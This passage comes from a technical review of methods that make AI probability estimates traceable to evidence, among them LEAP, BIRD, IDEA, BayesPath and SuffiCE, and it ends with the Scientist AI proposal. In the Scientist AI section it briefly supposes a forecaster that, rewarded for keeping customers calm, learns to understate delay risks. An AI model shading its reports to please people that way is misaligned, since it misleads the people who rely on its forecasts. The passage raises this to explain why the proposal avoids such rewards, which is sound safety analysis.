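| Posterior without the bulletin | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Only the ratios within a row of likelihoods matter. If the buyer doubled the bulletin's likelihoods of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10, the posterior would stay the same.

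Without the notice, the most likely outcome changes from "on time" to "up to a week late", with a probability of 51%. A buyer who plans around an on-time arrival should therefore check the notice first.

For a question like this, LEAP reports each item's contribution as the change in the probability of the leading option. The notice contributes 26 percentage points and the bulletin −6. The second figure understates the bulletin's effect, because the bulletin also nearly doubled the probability of a short delay, from 15% to 28%, and cut the probability of a long delay from 10% to 3%. A buyer worried mainly about a long delay would need the full table.

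### Does the formula forecast better?

Chen and colleagues compared LEAP with a single call in which the same model read all the same evidence at once. Their benchmark has 347 tasks. Fewer than half are forecasts. The rest are search questions whose answers already exist, rewritten as multiple choice or as estimates of a quantity. The table gives the results for the tasks with answer options.

| Model | Brier score: single call, LEAP | Accuracy: single call, LEAP |
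|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.231, 0.237 | 62.4%, 64.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.233, 0.234 | 62.7%, 65.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.264, 0.252 | 59.3%, 61.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.274, 0.210 | 64.7%, 68.7% |
| Grok 4.20 Fast | 0.297, 0.192 | 63.1%, 71.3% |

LEAP chose the right option more often with all five models, but it improved the Brier score with only three. The scores are also weak in absolute terms. For comparison, an equal split scores 0.25 with two options and 0.19 with four, because Chen and colleagues average the squared errors over the options. None of the five is a leading model of 2026, and stronger models might gain less from the formula.

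A closer analysis used GPT-5.4 mini on 60 of the tasks. Two of the controls gave the single call the same prior as LEAP, and one of these also averaged two answers to use about as many tokens as LEAP.

| Method | Tokens per task | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 5,733 | 0.269 | 0.184 |
| Single call with LEAP's prior | 6,521 | 0.251 | 0.151 |
| Average of two calls with LEAP's prior | 11,753 | 0.250 | 0.147 |
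| LEAP | 11,508 | 0.206 | 0.088 |
| LEAP without repeated calls per item | 5,869 | 0.222 | 0.122 |
| LEAP without grouping by source | not reported | 0.230 | 0.158 |
| LEAP without the prior | not reported | 0.281 | 0.213 |

Access to the prior explains a little over a quarter of LEAP's improvement in the Brier score, and a larger token budget explains almost none of it. Even without repeated calls, LEAP did better than the single call at nearly the same cost. But LEAP without the prior did worse than the single call. Removing the grouping raised the calibration error from 0.088 to 0.158, as one would expect if repeated reports had made the forecasts too confident.

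Grouping by website instead of by source gave a slightly lower calibration error, 0.080, but a higher Brier score, 0.214. It kept an average of 3.7 items per task instead of 4.4, so it probably also discarded some useful evidence.

Chen and colleagues suggest that better calibration explains why the Brier score didn't improve with DeepSeek and Gemini, since LEAP spreads its probabilities more cautiously. But they measured calibration on GPT-5.4 mini, whose Brier score did improve, so the explanation is untested for the other two. They also didn't compare LEAP with the single call after correcting its overconfidence. This correction could reproduce some of the gain in calibration but not the gain in accuracy, because it wouldn't change which option has the highest probability.

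These scores depend only weakly on the size of each update. When the researchers halved the strength of every likelihood on the log scale, the Brier score rose only from 0.206 to 0.217, and when they doubled it, the score rose to 0.214. Doubling the strength doubles every response ratio, so a system that overreacts by a factor of two can score almost as well as one that doesn't. A test of sensitivity would have to compare the likelihoods themselves with known ratios or with outcomes.

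### Judging factors instead of documents

A document may contain several facts that matter and many that don't. Three related systems therefore ask a model which factors affect an outcome in general before looking at the case at hand: *BIRD* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), *ANCHOR* (Qiu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) and *IDEA* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

| System | What the model estimates | How the formula combines it | Starting point |
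|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | The outcome's likelihood, in words, for complete combinations of factors | Multiplies the odds fitted to each factor | 50% |
| ANCHOR | The outcome's probability given one factor | Averages a simple Bayesian model and a network of related factors | 50% in the simple model |
| IDEA | The outcome's likelihood, in words, for complete combinations of factors | Adds fitted weights for factors and pairs of factors in log-odds | A fitted constant |

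BIRD first has a model describe situations that would make an outcome more likely and summarise them as factors with possible values. If the decision is where to put a charging station, one factor might be how busy the road is. BIRD then generates up to 128 random combinations, each with a value for every factor, and has the model rate each combination on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The idea is that models judge complete descriptions more reliably than partial ones.

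Each step on the scale stands for a fixed number, such as 20% for "unlikely". BIRD searches for a probability $p_j$ for each factor value so that the following formula comes as close as possible to these numbers:

$$P = \frac{\prod_j p_j}{\prod_j p_j + \prod_j (1-p_j)}$$

This is the buyer's log-odds sum with a starting value of zero. To judge a site, a model decides which factor values the site's description implies, and BIRD averages over the possible values of any factor the description leaves open. In one example, OpenAI's o1 model gave four sites only two different probabilities, while BIRD gave each site a different one. Feng and colleagues report that BIRD's estimates agreed with human judgments in 30% more cases than the model's direct estimates.

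BIRD can't give an informed answer when a description matches none of its factors. Qiu and colleagues found that this happened in about 12% of cases on a set of everyday decisions. ANCHOR therefore generates factors in repeated rounds, sorts them into themes and searches the themes for factors that match the case. This reduced the share of cases without a match to 0.05%.

The main test gave each system two facts that support the same outcome and checked whether it agreed with people about which fact supports it more, or whether both support it equally. Perfect agreement scores 1 and random guessing 0.333. With Qwen2.5-72B, ANCHOR scored 0.606 and the model's direct estimates scored 0.470. BIRD scored 0.421 when its unmatched cases counted against it and 0.526 when the researchers forced it to find a match. No system scored above 0.31 on the pairs that people considered equal. The test suggests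 that ANCHOR ranks the strength of evidence better than BIRD or direct estimation, but does not show that it moves the probability by the right amount or gives equally strong facts the same probability.

More factors helped only when ANCHOR grouped them by theme. Without that step, its score fell from 0.596 to 0.400 in a separate comparison with the same model, well below the direct estimates. A longer list contains more overlapping factors, and the simple formula counts each one as new evidence.

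### The missing base rate

The 50% starting point in BIRD and ANCHOR is a problem when an outcome is much more or less common than its opposite. ANCHOR asks a model for the probability of the outcome given a factor, $P(\text{late} \mid A)$, and uses it in place of the likelihood $P(A \mid \text{late})$. The resulting odds equal the likelihood ratio only if late and punctual arrivals were equally probable before considering $A$.

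In the shipping case, a well-informed model would estimate the probability of a late arrival at 50% (odds of 1) given report A alone and 11.1% (odds of 0.125) given report B alone. Multiplying these odds gives 0.125, or a probability of 11.1%, but the correct answer is 33.3%. Both estimates already include the 20% base rate, so the formula counts it twice.

The model could instead answer as if late and punctual arrivals were equally likely. It would then give 80% for report A and 33.3% for report B. The formula combines these into 66.7%, which reflects both reports correctly but leaves out the base rate.

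BIRD avoids the double count because it fits the whole formula to judgments of complete cases. But the formula has no separate entry for the base rate, so the fit has to spread it over the factors. The entry for port queues would contain part of the general rate of delays, so an auditor would be wrong to read it as the effect of the queues alone. LEAP's explicit prior and IDEA's fitted constant keep the base rate separate from the effects of the factors.

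### Learned labels and editable weights

He et al. object to BIRD's fixed meanings for verbal labels, because nobody knows which number a model's "unlikely" corresponds to. IDEA estimates these numbers together with the weights of the factors. It starts with standard values for the labels, fits the weights, adjusts the values to agree better with the fitted model, and repeats until the results settle. The labels must keep their order, so "likely" can never get a lower value than "unlikely".

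Learning the values instead of fixing them raised the average score across five datasets by 6.8 percentage points. With Qwen3-32B, IDEA averaged 78.6%, slightly above GPT-5.2's 77.9%. However, the fitting uses only the model's own ratings, not actual outcomes. It can find the numbers that make those ratings most consistent with one another, but if the model consistently exaggerated a risk, the weights would reflect that exaggeration.

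IDEA's formula for $N$ factors, each of which is either present ($f_j = 1$) or absent ($f_j = 0$), is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \sum_{j}\beta_j f_j + \sum_{i<j}\gamma_{ij}f_i f_j$$

The constant $\alpha$ is the starting value, and $\beta_j$ is the weight of factor $j$. The weight $\gamma_{ij}$ applies only when factors $i$ and $j$ are both present, so the formula can represent evidence that matters only in combination.

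A person can also edit the weights. In a loan example, setting the weight of credit history to zero raises an applicant's probability of approval from 21.6% to 52.3%. This guarantees that the formula ignores credit history, which an instruction in a prompt can't guarantee. But credit history can still affect the estimate when an application doesn't mention another factor, such as stable employment, because IDEA asks a model to guess that factor from the full application. To exclude credit history completely, the user would have to remove it from the text as well.

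### Letting the model do the update

A system can keep an organised record of the evidence without using a formula to combine it. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes one such system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, which searches the web in up to ten steps. After each step, the model rewrites a short record of its probability, its confidence level, the main evidence for and against the claim, and the open questions.

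The model itself writes the new probability each time. "Bayesian" in the name describes an aim, because nothing in the system checks that each update follows Bayes' rule.

Murphy tested the system on 400 questions with 791 resolution dates and scored it with the Brier Index, which is $100 \times (1 - \sqrt{B})$ for a Brier score of $B$. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50, and a perfect one scores 100. Removing the written record lowered the index from 69.4 to 66.4, and removing web search lowered it to 64.9. When the system was also given current market prices, it was the only one of the five systems compared that clearly beat those prices on prediction-market questions.

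The record therefore improves forecasts, but it supports weaker tracing than LEAP's contributions do. A reader can see that the probability rose after a certain search and that the model added a certain fact to its notes. But the notes don't determine the probability, so the reader can't delete the fact and recalculate without running the model again. Like a chain of thought, the notes may also omit something that moved the estimate.

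The final forecast is also harder to trace because it averages the log-odds of five separate runs. On a question about whether the website WorldAtlas would adopt the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025, the runs' probabilities had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. One run's evidence included the site's use of fixed map images instead of Google's live maps, which made the change less likely. To explain the forecast, an auditor has to read all five records, and those records may emphasize different evidence.

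The advantage of this design is that the model receives the new evidence together with the old, so it can detect when an article repeats an earlier one or withdraws an earlier claim. LEAP's isolated calls can't do this. Chen and colleagues didn't include Murphy's system in their comparisons, so it is unclear which advantage matters more for accuracy.

### When one judge makes the same mistake repeatedly

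Combining the judgments by formula also multiplies the model's errors. Suppose three ports send independent reports, each with a true likelihood ratio of 2, and a model judges each ratio to be 4. The probability of a late arrival should rise from 20% to 66.7%, but the formula raises it to 94.1%. Grouping the reports by source wouldn't help, because the sources are independent and the errors are related only through the model that made all three judgments.

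*BayesPath* (Wong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in cancer diagnosis from microscope slides. A slide is too large to examine in full detail, so one model describes selected views of it and another scores how well each description fits the possible diagnoses. The first model often mistakes ovarian cancer for a common lung cancer. Two earlier systems, which let a language model combine the descriptions, diagnosed this lung cancer on 50% and 54% of the slides in one dataset, though only 5% of those slides had it.

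Multiplying the scores as if the views were independent, a method known as naive Bayes, made the system confidently wrong when the mistake recurred. BayesPath corrects for this in several ways. It divides each score by the average score that the same diagnosis gets on other slides, so a diagnosis that the model suggests everywhere counts for little. It also limits how much the views of one slide can add up to. For questions about a single slide, it replaces the product with an average:

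$$L = 1 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s}(\lambda_s - 1)$$

Here $\lambda_s$ is how much view $s$ favours a diagnosis, and $n$ is the number of views the system may examine. If three views each favour a diagnosis by a factor of 4, naive Bayes multiplies the diagnosis's weight by 64, while BayesPath multiplies it by 4. The limit makes repeated errors less harmful, but it also discards evidence when the views are independent. Shao and colleagues found that the instruction to count each source once has the same drawback.

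When many slides share the same list of possible diagnoses, BayesPath also estimates which diagnoses the model confuses. It doesn't need the true answers for this, because it uses patterns in how the model's labels for the views of each slide agree and disagree. It estimated that the model labels 41% of views from ovarian cancer slides as lung cancer, compared with 14% of views from uterine cancer slides. A "lung" label is therefore about three times as probable with ovarian cancer as with uterine cancer, so the formula counts it as evidence for ovarian over uterine cancer.

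Given the same descriptions, BayesPath's formula was more accurate on average than a language model that read them together, even when that model was larger. This is the most direct evidence that a formula can combine judgments better than a model. But estimating the confusions requires many similar cases, which hospitals have but forecasters of one-off events usually don't.

### What LEAP's trace can and can't show

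Chen and colleagues publish a case that shows how useful a full trace can be. The task was to estimate the highest price of Apple's shares on 23 January 2026. Software computed LEAP's prior from the latest seven daily highs, as a bell curve centred on $250.74 with a standard deviation of $7.52. One item of evidence reported an analyst's target price of $190. The model read this as an estimate of the next day's price, and LEAP automatically rejected it because it was more than eight standard deviations from the prior's centre.

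The final estimate was $250.16, with a standard deviation of $5.70. The actual high was $249.41, and the single call's estimate of $249.00 was slightly closer.

The trace also shows a probable double count that LEAP didn't catch. The item with the second-largest contribution, the previous day's high, was presumably already one of the seven prices behind the prior. Its leave-one-out contribution was only 15 cents, but that measures only how far the item moves the centre of the forecast. Without the item, the standard deviation would have been about $6.40, so the double count mainly made the forecast look too certain. An auditor can find this only because every entry is visible, and has to look beyond the reported contributions.

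Copies can also make a contribution misleading. If LEAP groups report A with an exact copy and keeps only report A in the calculation, the contribution it gives for report A is that of the whole group. But if someone withdrew report A, LEAP would keep the copy instead and the estimate wouldn't change.

The model names each item's source in a separate call, without seeing the other items, so LEAP groups two reports of the same bulletin together only if the model happens to describe their source in the same words. If it writes "port agent bulletin" for one and "harbour queue notice" for the other, LEAP counts the bulletin twice.

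### Where the trail stops

The formula shows exactly how much each item changed the forecast, but not why the model labelled an item as strong support. Of the buyer's answers to the manager, LEAP provides the record and the measure of influence, but not the justification.

One reply is that a small opaque step is easier to check than a large one. A colleague can read a single report, decide whether "strong support" describes it fairly, and rerun that one model call with an edited report. A developer can test the labels against outcomes. If items labelled as strong support for a delay appeared before 60% of late arrivals and 20% of punctual ones, the label's ratio should be 3 instead of 5.67. Chen and colleagues fixed their ratios in advance, so their forecasts lack this empirical support.

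Evidence that matters only in combination is a harder problem. In the earlier example of the ship with engine trouble and the buyer's cargo, a model that sees only one of the two reports should judge it irrelevant to the delivery. The estimate then stays at 20%, although the two reports together should raise it to 50%. Corrections cause a similar problem. If a later bulletin says that the queue in report A has cleared, a model that sees only report A still treats the queue as current.

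IDEA's weights for pairs can represent such combinations, but only for factors listed in advance. Alternatively, a developer could let a model link related reports before the separate calls and judge each linked set as one item. The formula would then treat the engine and cargo reports correctly, but a reader could trace the estimate only to the pair, not to each report.

Another weakness of factor-based systems is that a model chooses the factors. BIRD, ANCHOR and IDEA all assume that their list of factors is complete. If the list omits port queues, report A has no effect on the estimate, and nothing in the calculation reveals the omission. IDEA checks whether every relevant detail of a case matches some factor and adds factors if not, but a model makes this check too. Qiu and colleagues warn that biases and invented relationships can pass from the model into the formula, and that a system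 that almost never answers "unknown" may instead confidently match cases to the wrong factors.

It is also hard to assemble a probability by dividing the claim instead of the evidence. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) describes a system in which a model breaks a scientific claim into conditions that must all hold. A smaller model checks each condition against the evidence, and a fixed rule accepts the claim, rejects it or finds the evidence insufficient. A reader can see which condition failed, but the result depends on whether the model listed the right conditions. The system can also decline to answer when its confidence is low, and it takes that confidence from the condition with the clearest evidence, for or against. This score can't serve as the probability of the claim, because the probability that all the conditions hold can't be higher than the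 probability of the least likely one.

### Treating a model's reading as uncertain evidence

In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) proposes the Glassbox Framework, in which experts or public authorities choose the relevant factors and specify a Bayesian network. The network is a diagram of the factors with probabilities for how they depend on one another. A language model reads documents and suggests values for the factors, and the network computes the result. For a decision about welfare benefits, the factors would be the conditions in the law.

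The network shouldn't accept the model's readings as facts. Leonelli suggests entering each one as virtual evidence, which is a likelihood ratio for how strongly the reading supports a value. Suppose that in the shipping case a model flags 90% of messages that warn of a queue, but also 20% of those that don't. The port agent sends a warning before 40% of late arrivals and 10% of punctual ones. The probabilities of a flag are then

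$$P(\text{flag} \mid \text{late}) = 0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.48$$

$$P(\text{flag} \mid \text{punctual}) = 0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.27$$

The flag's likelihood ratio of 1.78 raises the probability of a late arrival from 20% to 30.8%. If the network treated the flag as a confirmed warning, it would use the full ratio of 4 and give 50%. The trail now includes the model's error rate, which an auditor can question like any other entry.

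This calculation requires known error rates. Leonelli notes that nobody has a principled way to derive them from the probabilities a model assigns to tokens. Where enough similar cases exist, developers can instead measure the error rates by comparing the model's readings with people's, or estimate them from unlabelled cases using BayesPath's method.

The network can also detect conflicting readings. In Leonelli's invented example, the model reads a benefit application and reports that the applicant is unemployed but may have a regular income. The network flags the conflict, which prompts the model to reread the bank statements and contracts. After the second reading, the applicant's probability of eligibility is 87%. This procedure could catch errors, but it could also hide unusual cases. If the model rereads the evidence only when its first reading contradicts the network, it won't recheck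 mistakes that agree with the network's assumptions.

Leonelli's paper is a proposal and reports no experiments. It also points out that in every system of this kind, if the network leaves out a legal condition or connects two factors wrongly, each step of the calculation will still follow from the one before. Officials may then trust the wrong result more than they would trust a bare answer from a language model, because it comes with a complete and orderly trace.

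## Can a model be trained so that its probabilities follow the evidence?

Training can make a model's probabilities follow the evidence more closely, at least for the kinds of evidence it trained on. In experiments, models have improved after seeing the same question with different evidence or after learning to imitate an ideal Bayesian reasoner. The Scientist AI, a more ambitious proposal, has so far been argued for formally but not tested as a system. Better training alone doesn't let an auditor trace a particular probability to the evidence that produced it.

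### What a proper score rewards

Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of past shipments and grades each forecast with a strictly proper score. If half of the shipments with only report A on file arrived late, the model gets the best expected score on them by forecasting a 50% chance of lateness. If a third of the shipments with both reports arrived late, the best forecast for them is 33.3%. A model that learns the best forecast for every set of reports therefore also changes its forecast by the right amount when it receives another report.

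Pre-training also uses a proper score. As *Everything Is Prediction* explains, pre-training grades a model by the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In theory, such a model should treat its prompt as evidence and update by Bayes' rule. Real language models only partly pass tests of this. Their predictions can change, for example, when someone reorders the examples in the prompt.

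Such failures may occur partly because training rewards good average performance. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* notes that even an optimal Bayesian predictor is defined by its average performance over a range of tasks. Suppose that one shipment in 10,000 has both report A and a notice of a strike, and that such shipments have an 80% chance of arriving late. A model that gives them a 20% chance adds 0.36 to its expected Brier score on those shipments but only 0.000036 to its average score, so training would do very little to correct the mistake.

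Twenty possible reports form more than a million combinations. Most of these may never appear in training, so the model has to extrapolate to them. If it has learned to add one log-odds entry per report, it will handle new combinations of independent reports correctly, but it will count copied reports twice unless the training included enough copies. A good average score can hide such errors, as it did for the model that Igoe and colleagues trained on biological results.

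### Training on the same question with different evidence

Training data usually contain each case with only one set of evidence. SuffiCE (Sufficiency Confidence Estimation), the method in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, instead pairs each question with many subsets of the evidence and trains a model to estimate, before answering, how likely its answer is to be correct.

The paper calls the question together with the available evidence an evidence state. If $p(x)$ is the share of correct answers the model gives in state $x$ and $c(x)$ is its confidence, evidence-state calibration has two requirements. Across all states with the same confidence, the average success rate must equal that confidence. And for any two states $s$ and $t$ of one question, the confidence must change as much as the success rate does:

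$$c(x_t) - c(x_s) \approx p(x_t) - p(x_s)$$

This is close to a formal definition of sensitivity, although it measures changes in percentage points instead of log-odds. The paper also proves that the average squared error on a question splits into an error in its average confidence and an error in how the confidence changes between its states:

$$\text{average of }(c-p)^2 = (\bar{c}-\bar{p})^2 + \frac{1}{2}\times\text{average of }\delta^2$$

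Here $\bar{c}$ and $\bar{p}$ are the question's average confidence and success rate, and $\delta$ is the change in confidence minus the change in success from one state to another. The last average runs over all ordered pairs of states, including each state paired with itself. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time without a key document and 100% of the time with it. If its confidence is 60% in both states, it is calibrated on average, so the error in the average is zero. The error in the changes is 0.16, and it can shrink only if the model's confidence changes when the document is added.

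To create the training targets, a frozen copy of the model answers the question ten times in each state, and the share of correct answers becomes the target $\hat{p}$. The model in training reads the same state and a prompt that offers the letters "A" for answering now and "S" for seeking more information. Its confidence is the probability of "A", renormalised against "S", so it takes a single forward pass. The training adjusts a small set of added weights to minimise

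$$-\hat{p}\log c - (1-\hat{p})\log(1-c)$$

This loss is strictly proper, and the average squared error can't exceed half the gap between the actual loss and the lowest possible one. If the gap is 0.02, for example, the typical error is at most 10 percentage points. The guarantee covers only the evidence states that the loss averages over, not combinations left out of training.

The researchers tested SuffiCE on clinical diagnosis and on questions that require several documents. In MIMIC, a set of real emergency admissions, the model chooses among four abdominal diseases. In MedQA, which comes from medical licensing exams, it names the diagnosis without a list of options. Each state contains the patient's history and a subset of the physical examination, imaging and other tests. In MuSiQue, an answer depends on three Wikipedia paragraphs. The researchers replaced missing paragraphs with related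 but unhelpful ones, so a model couldn't judge the evidence by counting paragraphs.

The table gives Brier scores, which here measure the squared distance between the confidence and the success rate instead of a single outcome. Each cell shows the scores for the untrained confidence, the same confidence after a simple statistical rescaling, and the confidence after SuffiCE.

| Model | MIMIC | MedQA | MuSiQue |
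|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.143, 0.097, 0.085 | 0.132, 0.108, 0.103 | 0.122, 0.097, 0.086 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.124, 0.110, 0.098 | 0.268, 0.134, 0.107 | 0.197, 0.099, 0.078 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.127, 0.099, 0.080 | 0.143, 0.126, 0.091 | 0.182, 0.123, 0.092 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.219, 0.124, 0.105 | 0.223, 0.150, 0.141 | 0.184, 0.142, 0.134 |

SuffiCE lowered the Brier score by up to 60% compared with the untrained confidence, but by only 5–28% compared with the rescaled confidence. Much of the improvement therefore came from correcting the general level of confidence. SuffiCE also raised AUROC, the ranking score used in the PRISM tests, by up to 0.16, which rescaling can't do because it doesn't change which states rank above others.

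### Does the trained confidence respond to the right evidence?

The MuSiQue questions allow a direct test because the number of useful paragraphs can stay fixed while their content changes. In one type of question, each paragraph supplies a fact needed to understand the next, and the last contains the answer. Given only the first two paragraphs, the model was right 6% of the time. Its confidence was 71% without training and 16% with it. When the researchers replaced one of those two with the last paragraph, the success rate and the trained confidence rose, while the untrained confidence stayed about the same.

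A MedQA case about a newborn with a blocked bowel shows a similar difference. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B.

| Evidence | Correct answers | Untrained confidence | Trained confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 20% | 96% | 50% |
| History and examination | 40% | 99% | 47% |
| History and X-ray | 40% | 99% | 51% |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 100% | 100% | 97% |

Only the biopsy settles the diagnosis, and the trained confidence rises sharply once the biopsy result is available. It follows the weaker evidence less convincingly. After the examination, correct answers rose from two in ten to four in ten, but the trained confidence fell by three points. With only ten answers per state, that rise could be chance, but a confidence of 50% after the history alone still looks too high.

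Across all pairs of states, the correlation between changes in confidence and changes in success rose from 0.25–0.45 before training to 0.39–0.72 after it, depending on the model and dataset. The average gap between the two changes fell from 22–38 percentage points to 18–29. Part of the remaining gap is sampling noise, but the trained models were clearly better at responding to the evidence that matters than at changing their confidence by exactly the right amount.

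This result depended on showing the model incomplete evidence during training. Training Qwen3.5-9B for the same number of steps on complete evidence only gave a correlation of 0.25 on MIMIC, instead of 0.39. That model had learned which cases were difficult, but not what each missing test would have contributed.

The skill transferred only partly between the two medical datasets. A model trained on MedQA ranked MIMIC cases better than the untrained model, but its Brier score was worse (0.167 compared with 0.124). Its probabilities still reflected the lower success rate of MedQA. A developer who uses such a model in a new field would have to correct its overall confidence again.

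SuffiCE estimates the chance that an answer is correct, which can move in the opposite direction from the probability of an event. When the probability of a late arrival is 20%, the best answer is "on time", and the correct confidence in it is 80%. Report A raises the probability of a late arrival to 50%, so the correct confidence in "on time" falls to 50%.

A developer could adapt the method to events by hiding some of the reports on past shipments and training on the outcomes. The targets would be much noisier because each shipment has only one outcome, whereas a model can answer the same question ten times.

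### Learning from an ideal reasoner

Bayesian teaching trains a model on the guesses of a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly, instead of on noisy outcomes. Qiu, Sha and colleagues tested this method on a flight-booking task in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights, then learns which one the simulated user prefers. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The assistant has to infer from the user's choices how much they care about each feature.

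The ideal program can keep a probability for each possible user because there are only 624. It starts by treating them all as equally likely, then updates the probabilities after every choice. If a user picks an expensive direct flight over a cheap one with two stops, users who care only about price become less likely.

Without training, the models barely learned from the choices. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, they often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming everyone wants the cheapest flight. Asking them to reason in writing or giving them 30 rounds didn't help much.

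The researchers then trained three models on conversations in which the assistant was either the ideal program or an "oracle" that always had access to the user's choice. The table shows the share of correct recommendations after one round and after five. Random guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on the right answers | Trained on the ideal program's guesses |
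|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37%, 37% | 50%, 61% | 57%, 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36%, 38% | 48%, 62% | 57%, 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37%, 37% | 43%, 53% | 55%, 68% |

The ideal program scored 58% after one round and 81% after five. Its guesses were often wrong, particularly in early rounds, but the models learned more from them than from the right answers.

This is probably because the program's guesses depend only on the evidence. Suppose the choices so far give three flights a 50%, 30% and 20% chance of being the user's favourite. The oracle recommends the flights in those proportions, using information that isn't in the model's input, while the ideal program always recommends the most probable flight. A proper score rewards the model for learning the proportions from the oracle, which it could do with unlimited data, but the program's consistent guesses are easier to learn from when data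 is limited.

The same consistency is a drawback for anyone who wants a probability. A model that perfectly copies the program's recommendations gives the top flight 100%, even when the evidence supports only 50%. Bayesian teaching in this form therefore trains a model to choose well from the evidence, but not to report how probable each option is. A developer who wanted probabilities could train the model on the program's probabilities instead of its recommendations.

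Qiu and colleagues report that the skill carried over to other versions of the flight task, to hotel recommendations and to a web shop with real products, for which an exact Bayesian program would be hard to write. This is useful evidence of transfer, but all these tasks involve inferring someone's preferences from their choices, so the results don't show that the models would weigh a port agent's report correctly.

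### Does Bayesian behaviour come from Bayesian beliefs?

A model could recommend the right flights without representing the user's preferences. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines the activations of the trained Gemma model and compares that model with the version trained on the right answers.

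The Bayesian-trained model agreed with the ideal program on 84% of recommendations, compared with 69% for the other version. Reordering the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either. Probes could recover approximate beliefs about the user's preferences from the middle layers of both models, though more accurately from the Bayesian-trained one.

To test whether the models used these beliefs, the researchers mixed in activations typical of a user with a strong preference, such as one for short flights. They then checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. The Bayesian-trained model scored 77% on this test, where chance is about 50%, and the other version scored 52%. Random changes of the same size to the activations had almost no effect.

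Finally, they used the ideal program's formula to calculate recommendations from the beliefs found by the probes. Agreement with the ideal program rose by only 2 points for the Bayesian-trained model but by 9 points for the version trained on right answers. That version apparently contained information about the user that it didn't fully use.

These results suggest that Bayesian training changed how the model used evidence internally, not just which answers it copied. But Tsvilodub and colleagues had to change eight layers and more than 30 token positions to affect the recommendations, because changing a single position had no effect. The beliefs are spread through the network, so they are hard to inspect individually. The trained models also put more probability on their preferred flight than the ideal program did, as expected after training on recommendations.

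### The Scientist AI proposal

A flight-booking task has only a few hundred possible users, so a program can calculate the exact answer. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a model towards the correct posterior for any question that has a true or false answer. The proposed design, called the Scientist AI, is mainly meant to make AI safer by producing a predictor with no goals of its own, but it also addresses how a model should treat unreliable evidence.

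Ordinary training text mixes facts, errors and lies. The Scientist AI would first rewrite most of it as records of who claimed what. For example, "There is a queue at the port" would become "The port agent wrote on 3 May that there is a queue at the port". The rewritten sentence is true as long as the message exists, even if there is no queue. Only direct measurements, the results of executed computations and proven statements would enter the data as facts.

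The model would treat whether there is a queue as a latent variable, which it never observes directly and must infer from the claims. Suppose the port has a queue on 30% of days, and the agent reports one on 90% of days with a queue and 10% of days without. The agent's report of a queue then raises the probability from 30% to 79%. If a newsletter merely copies the report, the probability should stay at 79%. If the newsletter sent its own equally reliable reporter, who also found a queue, it should rise to 97%. Training the model this way would give it a principled basis for discounting hearsay and copies.

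The target for any statement $y$ in context $x$ is the posterior

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

where $P_0$ is a broad prior over possible explanations of the world and $D_n$ is the rewritten dataset of $n$ records. Training would minimise an objective that is zero only when the predictor matches this posterior on every question. It would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. A forecaster rewarded for keeping customers calm, for example, might learn to understate the risk of delays whatever the reports said.

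The predictor has to approximate this posterior because an exact calculation would be impossible in practice. A second component, the Explainer, would propose latent statements relevant to a question, such as whether the queue exists and whether the newsletter copied the agent. The predictor would then estimate the probability of each statement and average over the possibilities.

### What the proposal proves and what it assumes

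The paper's theorems are about a predictor that meets a long list of conditions. The table separates the proofs about accuracy and safety from the parts they depend on.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| If the predictor approaches the posterior on typical questions, unjustified confidence becomes vanishingly rare | Proved |
| With enough computation, training makes the predictor approach the posterior | Assumed |
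| Underlying facts explain the data better than a list of claims does | Assumed, with informal arguments |
| The predictor understands factual statements as people intend them | Assumed, with suggested tests |
| Software can sort raw text into facts and claims | A requirement, without a completed algorithm |
| The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor has an upper bound | Proved under conditions, but the size of the bound rests on informal arguments |

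The proof about unjustified confidence is short because it assumes the difficult part, that the predictor's error shrinks towards zero on almost all questions. A failure occurs when, for example, the predictor gives a claim more than 95% but the posterior is below 90%. Such failures must disappear if the error shrinks as assumed, but the paper doesn't test whether it does in a trained system. Existing models partly fail Bayesian consistency tests, which is a reason for caution, although those models weren't trained on this objective or on rewritten data.

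Even a model that matched the posterior perfectly could give the wrong probability because, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, the posterior can be wrong if the prior is poor or the data are insufficient. Another risk is that the software that sorts facts from claims could record a faulty sensor reading as a fact. The posterior is then calculated as if the reading were certain, and later evidence can't correct it. The paper recommends checking data quality and increasing uncertainty where such errors are possible.

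One objection that Bengio and colleagues address is that almost all text outside mathematics and science would consist of claims, so the predictor might learn what people say about a subject without learning to answer factual questions about it. They reply that whenever a source claims something, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim as a latent variable, so training would cover factual statements in every field. But in a field with few measurements, little would tie those variables to the facts, and the paper treats success there as something to verify by experiment.

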